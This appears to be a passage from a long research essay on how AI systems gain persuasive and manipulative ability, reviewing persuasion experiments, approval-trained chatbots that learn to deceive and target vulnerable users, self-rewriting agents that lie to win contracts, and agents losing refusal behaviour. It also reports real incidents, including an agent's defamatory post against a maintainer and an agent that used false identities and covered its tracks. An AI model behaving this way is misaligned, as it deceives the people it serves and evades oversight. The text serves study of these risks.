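The study in the second row is good evidence that general ability brings some persuasive skill with it. The researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training on ordinary conversations, none of it designed to make them persuasive. The larger models were still more persuasive.

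But each further gain of the same size requires ten times as much computation. On this trend, a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the largest ones in the study would gain only about 3.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than that, although they were probably the same size.

The comparison shows that post-training can matter more than size, but not that the training has to be about persuasion. OpenAI did not publish what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, and it may have made the model more persuasive by accident while trying to make it more helpful or better informed.

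Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. The researchers told the models to use one of several strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views were both less effective than that simple instruction.

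Personal information helped surprisingly little. Some models were given the listener's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, but no method of using this information added more than one point.

### A scorer trained on people

The researchers also tried two kinds of training aimed directly at persuasion. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study. This had no detectable effect on how persuasive the models were.

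In the second, they built a reward model, which is a model trained to score another model's outputs. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far the listener's opinion moved, so that it could predict that movement from the conversation up to any given point. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the listener saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

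This worked well for open models. A small one, Llama-3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The developers' own models gained much less, possibly because their drafts were similar to each other, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

Choosing among drafts doesn't change the weights of the model that writes them, so in the terms used earlier it is an edit to the scaffold. A self-modifying system could easily write the code for this, but the code is useless without the reward model, which was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people.

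### Facts, and their accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think the most effective methods worked mainly by getting models to make more checkable claims. They counted these claims in about 91,000 conversations. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation in effects. This supports the idea that knowledge can substitute for social skill.

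The facts were often wrong, though. The researchers used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when it followed the instruction to use facts and 78 per cent under other instructions. Its claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than those of the August 2024 version. The reward model reduced the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 percentage points. Imitating successful conversations, which had not made models more persuasive, made them more accurate.

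The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Either way, a self-improving system that kept whatever changes raised its persuasion score would probably become less accurate, even if nobody intended it to.

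Combining the best model, instructions and training produced an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.5 points. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

### Whether newer models persuade better

If persuasive skill comes with general ability, newer models should be more persuasive even when nobody trains them for it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. The researchers gave none of the models special training in persuasion. In the first of two experiments, the models argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. This raised the share of people who agreed by 20 percentage points on average, compared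 with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. An earlier study with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertisements.

Chen and his co-authors conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They may be right, but their evidence for a trend comes mostly from comparing separate studies. Their own two experiments don't show a clear improvement from one generation of models to the next. On the minimum wage, the newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differed from the older ones by −0.5 to +2.8 percentage points. Even the results for a single model, xAI's Grok 4, differed by 2 points between the two experiments, partly because it argued only one side of the question in the first and both sides in the second.

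Grok 4 is also evidence against the view that general ability is enough to make a model persuasive. According to xAI, it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's slightly older model o3 on a very hard test of expert knowledge, but Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, but they were not the best at everything else.

These experiments also suggest that filling a conversation with facts is not always the best way to persuade. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but the same instruction cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In the conversations, opinions moved most when the model urged the listener to do something concrete, such as signing a petition. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. These conversation findings are only correlations,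 and a model may suggest a petition after the listener has already begun to agree. The experiments also covered two issues instead of 707.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which larger models were more persuasive, but notes that the effect may have a ceiling.

### Persuading without reading minds

A model might be good at persuading people and bad at working out what they think. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game designed to separate the two abilities. A persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The listener doesn't know four facts about the proposals. If the persuader reveals two particular facts, the listener will choose the persuader's proposal, but a listener who learns all four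 will choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to know what the listener values and already knows to decide which facts to reveal.

In the first experiment, the listener was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. o3 did extremely well when the researchers told it what the listener knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions.

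The researchers then replaced the program with people, who played a role in one experiment and acted on their own opinions in another. This time o3 did better than the human persuaders, and the difference was statistically significant when o3 knew the listener's views in advance. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded through rhetoric and other methods that work on people but not on the program.

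This is probably the clearest evidence that a model can be persuasive without much social skill in the usual sense. It concerns one model from April 2025, and later models may be better at asking questions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that newer models persuaded people better than expert humans did, but lost their advantage when they had to write as slowly and briefly as a person.

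Knowledge may be a poor substitute in cases like the programmer's. Its eleven pages of benchmarks were full of correct facts, but the manager stopped reading on the first page. The people in these experiments, by contrast, had agreed to take part and were willing to read what the model wrote. The manager may also have a reason for refusing that he hasn't mentioned, such as an earlier failure that his boss blamed on him. If so, facts about the software won't help until the programmer finds out about that reason, and o3 did badly at finding things out.

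### Learning from records

A system without people to practise on could still learn from records of other people's attempts to persuade. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive texts, and then on a public collection of arguments that Anthropic had gathered for research on persuasion. They compared the versions of the model by showing their texts to 835 Americans.

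Training on the arguments increased the average change in opinion by 73 per cent compared with the conspiracy training alone. The researchers then used people's ratings to show the model which of two arguments for the same claim had been more persuasive, but this produced no detectable further gain. The ratings came from the same collection as the arguments, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from that collection.

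The first result conflicts with the finding that imitating persuasive conversations made no difference. However, the two studies used different data, and Dalmiere and colleagues tested written texts rather than conversations. Their results also warrant caution because they did not register their analysis in advance and, unlike most other research, found GPT-4's texts no more persuasive than neutral ones. Their study still suggests that a sealed system could gain some persuasive skill from public records, up to a limit that depends on the records.

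### Practising on simulated listeners

A model can practice persuasion on simulated listeners, which cost little and don't tire. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and gradually does more of what earns rewards. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned records of people persuading each other into reinforcement learning environments and found that even small models became much more persuasive in them.

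*ToMAP* (2025) trains a persuader with a simple reward based on how much the simulated listener's agreement rises from one reply to the next. If an argument moves a simulated manager's agreement from 0.3 to 0.5, the persuader is rewarded for the gain of 0.2. The method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) measures the listener's beliefs separately from what it says, by probing them after each visible reply. A persuader trained this way also succeeded against listener models it had not encountered in training.

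Success against unfamiliar models would be encouraging if models changed their minds for the same reasons as people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. They asked eight models to play the poster and judge each reply separately.

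The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.08 and 0.18. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because an author overlooked a good reply or forgot to mark it. But the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. A persuader that succeeds with one model may therefore succeed with others for reasons that have no effect on a person.

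The models systematically favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, while people were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. If it practised on such a model, the programmer might learn to repeat the manager's words back to him when something new would have worked better.

Some simulated listeners behave more like real people than others. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated and real users just after a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something they said. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5 per cent of the time after a challenge and 8.2 per cent after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases. It objected mainly when the chatbot was wrong, which made much less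 difference to real users. However, another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude responded to challenges and endorsements much as real users did.

Huang concludes that researchers should check each simulator rather than assume it works. One check may not be enough when a model trains against a simulator, because the model may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, as a system can exploit an AI judge's biases.

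The reward model trained on 56,283 conversations is the best example of a substitute whose results carried over to people. It only scored replies and didn't fully simulate a listener, but it had learned from real changes of opinion, and the researchers tested the replies it chose on new people. Practice without people seems most likely to work when the substitute already contains a lot of information about people.

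### How many people it takes to notice an improvement

A system that rewrote its method of programming could test within minutes whether the new version was better. Testing a new method of persuasion would take longer, because people's opinions vary for many reasons unrelated to the system, and it would need enough conversations for these other influences to average out.

Assume that people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, after allowing for where each person started. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of 1 point, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed for each version is:

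2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 1)² ≈ 6,300

The assumed standard deviation of 20 points is reasonable. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a comparison of 1,396 conversations with 1,081 others had a margin of error of about 1.65 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly that size. The median conversation in those experiments lasted 14 minutes. At that length, 6,300 conversations take about 1,460 hours.

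Smaller gains are much harder to detect, because halving the gain quadruples the number of people.

| Gain to detect | People per version | Hours of conversation per version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 390 | 90 |
| 2 points | 1,570 | 370 |
| 1 point | 6,300 | 1,460 |
| Half a point | 25,100 | 5,900 |

A system that started out clumsy could confirm its first large improvements by testing them on fairly few people. Later improvements would probably be smaller, so each would take more people to confirm. In Bostrom's terms, the recalcitrance of social skill would rise as the system got better.

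Detecting a 1-point difference between two versions takes about 12,600 conversations. If each conversation lasts 14 minutes, a system that can talk to only one person at a time would need four months without a break, while a system talking to 10,000 people at once would need 28 minutes. A system in a sealed laboratory could not make the comparison. Even if the five engineers who looked after it were willing to talk all day, it would have too few people to test on, and they would soon know its arguments.

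Money is not the main obstacle to practice with people. The listeners in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, so the conversation time for one such comparison would cost about £35,000. At the same rate, the conversations behind the reward model would cost about £100,000 if they lasted the average nine minutes. These sums are large for a university department but not for a leading AI company. The argument that practice with people is too expensive is therefore weak if a company helps the AI, and much stronger if the AI has to arrange the practice itself.

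A system may also need fewer conversations than these calculations suggest. They give the number needed to confirm that one version is better than another, but a reward model can learn something from every conversation and apply it to later ones. On the other hand, most users want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email, and they don't rate their opinions from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. A deployed system would have to rely on rougher signs of success, such as a purchase or a user writing that it had changed their mind. Even with more users, it would still take a month to find out whether an effect lasts a month.

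Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. How much a system can learn from these conversations depends on whether anyone records the results and lets it use them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers worked on the 2026 experiments, doesn't let those researchers share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with changes of opinion could be used to train persuasive models. Such records could give even an isolated system some of the experience it lacks.

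Without people or such records, a self-improving system could still become fairly persuasive. It could learn and present more facts, and some persuasive skill might come with its general improvements. On present evidence, that might be enough to outdo most people in a written argument with a willing reader. Going far beyond that would be much harder, because the system couldn't tell which changes made it more persuasive. It is therefore hard to reconcile the old argument, in which a machine becomes a master manipulator in isolation and then meets its first human, with how AI systems learn persuasion today. A system could become highly persuasive much more easily if millions of people already used it and it could experiment on them and see the results.

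## Whether manipulation appears without being asked for

A chatbot trained on users' approval, like the earlier one that flattered lonely users, can learn to manipulate people without a plan or any ill will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of its replies flatter the user and the rest are frank. Users approve of 70 per cent of the flattering replies and 60 per cent of the frank ones. If the company repeatedly trains the chatbot to write more replies like the approved ones, each round multiplies the ratio of flattering to frank replies by 7/6. About half the replies are flattering after 30 rounds, and about 99 per cent after 60.

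This can start only if the chatbot occasionally flatters someone, because training can't reward a reply that never occurs. Flattering replies must also receive more reward than frank ones. If users liked both equally, the share of flattering replies would stay near 1 per cent.

A self-modifying system can go through the same process without a company to train it. Suppose the programmer keeps any change to its letter-writing instructions that gets more signatures from managers. If false claims get more signatures, it will end up with instructions that produce false claims.

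### Learning from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other models playing the users. They deliberately chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble.

In one conversation, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the other conversations, it learned to encourage people who wanted to steal or take drugs, to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

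Before this training, the model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

Not every user rewards harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2 per cent did. The model learned to recognise these users from their backgrounds and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. This would be hard to notice, since a company that checked 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). However, the researchers gave these users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and real users may be harder to recognise.

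The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure a company. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped somewhat more, but the trained model sometimes then manipulated users in subtler ways.

The users in these experiments were all simulated. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from the same year by Wen and others, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the annotators who rate their answers to factual and coding questions. Such a model learns to make its answers look right, which is easier than making them right when the annotator can't tell the difference.

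### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when models compete for an audience. Two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities said what they thought of both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the message that most of the simulated people chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what each person had thought.

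The models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, a separate model, GPT-4o, checked their messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each kind before and after the second version of the training.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
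| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten comparisons show an increase, and in the tenth, Llama's posts became more accurate. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, though El and Zou usually report them as relative changes. Their most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation from Qwen, whose posts containing it rose from 1.66 to 4.79 in every hundred.

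El and Zou also tested the Llama model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). Training on simulated buyers had made the model somewhat more persuasive to real ones. Deception can't explain much of that gain. The trained model misrepresented the product in only 0.32 more pitches per hundred, so even if all of those pitches had won because of the false claim, they would account for about 0.3 points of its 6.2-point lead over an even split.

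It is also hard to explain Qwen's sales pitches as the result of a model learning that lying works. After the simpler version of the training, it won only 50.08 per cent of comparisons with the original model, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. Some of the false claims look more like carelessness than strategy. In one post, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which would hardly have made the post more popular. Training a model to write livelier copy may simply make it less careful with facts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive models also made less accurate claims.

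### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lets agents change themselves, whereas researchers changed the models in the experiments described so far. Two agents compete for a contract, and each has a private profile that lists its true skills, costs and delivery time. A client chooses between them based only on what they say. An auditor, which can see the profiles, counts the false claims. Both the client and the auditor are GPT-4o.

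After a session, the agent learns whether it won, considers why, and rewrites its own instructions. It does this once, and its weights do not change. Ying and colleagues tested six models on 50 contracts. In the results below, the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Turns with a false claim, before | Turns with a false claim, after | Contracts won, before | Contracts won, after |
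|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 78 | 6 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 70 | 4 | 36 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 48 | 10 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52 | 68 | 8 | 44 |
| Kimi K2 | 44 | 56 | 2 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40 | 60 | 4 | 20 |

Self-modification increased deception that was already present in the agents, although Ying and colleagues describe it as emerging spontaneously. Depending on the model, the agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions at the start and in 90 to 98 per cent after the rewrite.

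It is also unclear how much the extra lies helped. The average number of false claims per session rose only from 3.3 to 3.7, while the average share of contracts won rose from 6 to 37 per cent. The agents probably improved their bids in other ways too.

The starting figures come from sessions in which each agent spoke only once, so the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with one. For Qwen, however, the paper reports 52 and 88 per cent respectively. The win rates of the two competing agents also add up to no more than 12 per cent for each model, although the client was instructed to pick one of them. The paper explains neither discrepancy, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

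No person was deceived in these sessions, but two human experts reviewed 50 of them and chose the same winner as GPT-4o 96 per cent of the time. This suggests that the same claims would also work on people who have no other information. A real client, however, could ask for references and would remember a contractor who missed the last deadline.

In a smaller comparison with three models and ten contracts, Ying and colleagues gave the agents different guidance on how to revise their instructions. All the agents were allowed to deceive. The researchers gave some no further guidance, encouraged some to deceive, and warned others not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation.

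Agents that received the warning made false claims in about 40 per cent of their turns, compared with as many as 82 per cent for agents without guidance. But Gemini and Kimi made more false claims in total, 5.3 to 5.4 per session instead of about 3.7, apparently because they made more of them in fewer turns. Gemini still won every contract.

The researchers then took strategies that had developed on one contract and tried them on nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won all nine with strategies from the agents that had been encouraged to deceive. Qwen won 67 per cent with the strategy that had developed under the warning. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception carries over to new situations more easily than honesty does. This is plausible, since any bidder can promise to meet any deadline, while an honest bidder needs a real advantage to point to each time. But the clients never found out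 whether the winner kept its promises, which removed the main disadvantage of lying.

The agents' written reflections suggest that many of the false claims were deliberate. When allowed to deceive but given no guidance, Gemini chose deception in 80 per cent of its turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. When the researchers asked the agents to assess their own statements, those given no guidance recognised every deception the auditor had found. When encouraged to deceive, Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about 30 per cent of their deceptions. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception. It may only mean that the agents had adopted a narrower definition of lying, since Kimi described its misleading statements as "bluffing" in one reflection.

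### Weaker safeguards

Developers train models to refuse many harmful requests. An agent that changes itself to get better at its work may accidentally lose some of this restraint. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in agents that trained their own models, added to their memories, made or adopted tools, or reorganised the steps of their work.

Models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated became less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that kept notes on its software repairs initially refused 99.4 per cent of harmful coding requests, but later refused only 54.4 per cent. Another agent changed its workflow to make three attempts at each task and combine them. Its refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, apparently because it preferred the most detailed attempt, which could also be the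 most harmful one when the request was harmful.

On average, the agents made or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in software that an agent might adopt, the most careful of six models rejected it only 7.28 per cent of the time. These results have no starting point for comparison, so they don't show whether the agents got worse.

Almost none of this concerned influence on people. The closest examples come from agents that remembered which of their past actions had earned high ratings. In a 100-round simulation, a customer-service agent behaved safely until about round 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This is influence in a sense, but the customer gains money at the company's expense. In a more disturbing example, a medical agent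 told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because soothing messages had worked well before.

Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models on 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good ratings over what the user or the business needed in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the memories, no model did so in any case. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so this part of the study shows what models do with misleading experience, not how often they would acquire it.

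The refusal tests may still be relevant to manipulation, because the training that makes a model refuse to write malicious code probably also discourages it from deceiving people. If so, self-modification might weaken both tendencies. The study did not test whether the agents that refused less also lied more.

### Two cases with real people

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes an attack on him in February 2026. He helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He rejected a small code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, about 1,100 words long, which accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

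The agent, MJ Rathbun, could edit its own instructions. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, which keeps an agent's personality in a text file called a "soul" document. The default version invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. MJ Rathbun's version said that the agent was a programming god and should not stand down when it was right. Its operator later came forward anonymously and could not say when the line about not standing down had appeared. The agent may have added it, but there is no proof.

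There is also some doubt about who was responsible for the post. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, the operator claims not to have initiated the post or read it before publication, but nobody has verified this. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human only pretended to be an agent at 5 per cent.

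The attack didn't get the code accepted, and the agent later published an apology. But it persuaded some bystanders. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. That figure is his impression from reading the comments. We also can't tell from this case how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many agents had their code rejected and did nothing.

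In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally tested models' inclination to manipulate, not just their ability, while measuring how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet.

AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so these counts overstate how often the models manipulated people.

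That agent wanted to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

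The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't expected to need to. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve without breaking the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

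AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open whether the agent knew that the people were real. An agent that thinks it is playing against invented characters may be less reluctant to deceive them, though the maintainer would have received the same messages either way. Scientific American reported on the incident, but AISI declined its interview requests, so the public account depends mainly on AISI's own investigation. AISI says it intends to have METR review the incident independently.

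AISI doesn't attribute any of this to self-modification. Its report is evidence that a model can use manipulation to pursue a technical goal without first modifying itself.

### Imitation and incentives

A commenter on Shambaugh's post called language models mimicry programs that respond the way they have seen others respond on the internet. The internet contains many angry posts by programmers whose code was rejected, and an agent told that it is a programming god and must not stand down could imitate them.

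The objection is probably right about where much of this behaviour comes from. The origin makes little difference to the maintainer, who faces the same false identities whether the agent is imitating a con artist or has worked out the method for itself, but it matters more for predicting what a superintelligence would do. If models only imitate people, they should manipulate mainly where people would, and there would be less reason to expect their manipulation to grow as they improve themselves.

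But imitation alone doesn't explain the results of Williams and colleagues. Their model had already learned from human writing before the experiment, yet it mostly behaved well until users' ratings began to reward it for behaving badly. It had probably learned how to flatter and lie from human writing, but it learned from the ratings when to do so and with which users.

This leads to a different objection, that the systems were just following the incentives their designers set. In an example from Ying and colleagues, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise what the client wants, and the client judges them partly on whether they promise it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge designing the bidders this way to give them a reason to misrepresent themselves.

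Such experiments show that agents will lie when lying helps them, but not whether they would also lie if honesty worked just as well. Researchers could test this by giving one of the bidders a profile that meets every requirement and counting how often it still lies.

However, the old argument was only that an AI would often have a reason to manipulate people, because people control things that are useful for almost any goal. Many real situations resemble the website contract, with a deadline that nobody can meet and a customer who can't check what the seller says. AISI's case fits this argument better than the bidding does, because nobody designed the challenge to reward deceiving a software maintainer. The agent was trying to solve a technical problem, and a person stood in the way of its chosen solution.

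If incentives and instructions cause the behaviour, changing them should reduce it, and to some extent it does. Telling agents not to lie lowered the share of turns in which they lied. When Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, the rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. But an agent that can rewrite its instructions can also remove a rule against lying, and it has a reason to do so if the rule makes it lose contracts. The agents in the bidding experiment rewrote their instructions only once, so the experiment can't show whether such a rule would last.

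## How far persuasion can go

Even a very persuasive AI might still be limited by its listeners. In 2016, Cegłowski argued that the physicist Stephen Hawking could devote his whole career to studying cat behaviour and still not talk his cat into a carrier. He compared this to the position of an AI that starts out on a server without a body and has to get what it wants by talking to people. He also doubted that a mind far more intelligent than ours could think like a human, since we can't think like a cat.

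He didn't expect a body to help the AI much. Albert Einstein could have tried to force a cat into a carrier, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and he might have failed. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns on trucks set out to kill the country's emus, but the emus defeated them by scattering. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* retold the cat argument in June 2026.

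MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that "humans aren't cats". People act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so text alone is enough to persuade, hire or blackmail them. An AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could pay someone online to put it there. MIRI also thinks repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control.

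Language models have made this reply stronger, because they learn from human writing and so share a language with us. But the cat argument is still partly right. The cat stays out of the carrier whatever Hawking says to it, and a person can choose to be just as unresponsive. If the manager has a rule that he signs nothing until the security team has tested it, the programmer's letter makes no difference, however good it is. The programmer would have to persuade him to drop the rule or persuade the security team.

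Cegłowski describes a defence of this kind in the same talk. He says he is incredibly persuadable and used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies on the drive home and arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. The writer Scott Alexander had a similar experience with alternative histories. Each one convinced him until he read the rebuttal, and because the histories contradicted each other, he concluded that he couldn't trust his judgement of them. Someone who has learned this can hear an argument he can't answer and still not act on it. This defence also blocks good arguments. It is also hard to reconcile with the cat example, because Cegłowski recommends it against very clever people who "can argue you into the ground".

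### AI against human experts

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best evidence on how AI compares with skilled human persuaders. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The first three measured how far opinions shifted on ten UK policy positions, using the same 0 to 100 scale as the earlier study of 19 models. Listeners talked to either a human or one of six AI models, without being told which. A control group talked with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

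The researchers tried hard to find people who could compete with the AI and to give them favorable conditions. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters were allowed to choose the ten issues. The researchers also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Every group except the randomly chosen people competed for a top prize of £1,000.

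| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

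The AI's lead over the coached debaters is based on their results in the same experiment. By that measure, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before the coaching. The table shows a smaller gap, 4.6 points, because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.

No individual did better than the AI either, once the researchers allowed for chance. The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments, a coached debater, was 4 points behind the AI. Among listeners who had opposed a position at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. About half of the opponents who talked to the AI did not change sides.

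### Where the lead came from

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI models write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, and those models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

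Coaching the human debaters had less effect. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more checkable claims in each conversation. It made about 37 at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75 per cent. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had made things up.

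The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The paper's figures imply that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. The debaters must have done something else well, perhaps choosing better claims or responding more closely to what the listener had written. Slowing the AI also changed several things at once. Listeners enjoyed talking to it less and felt less understood, though the largest drops were in how much they had learned and how strong its arguments seemed.

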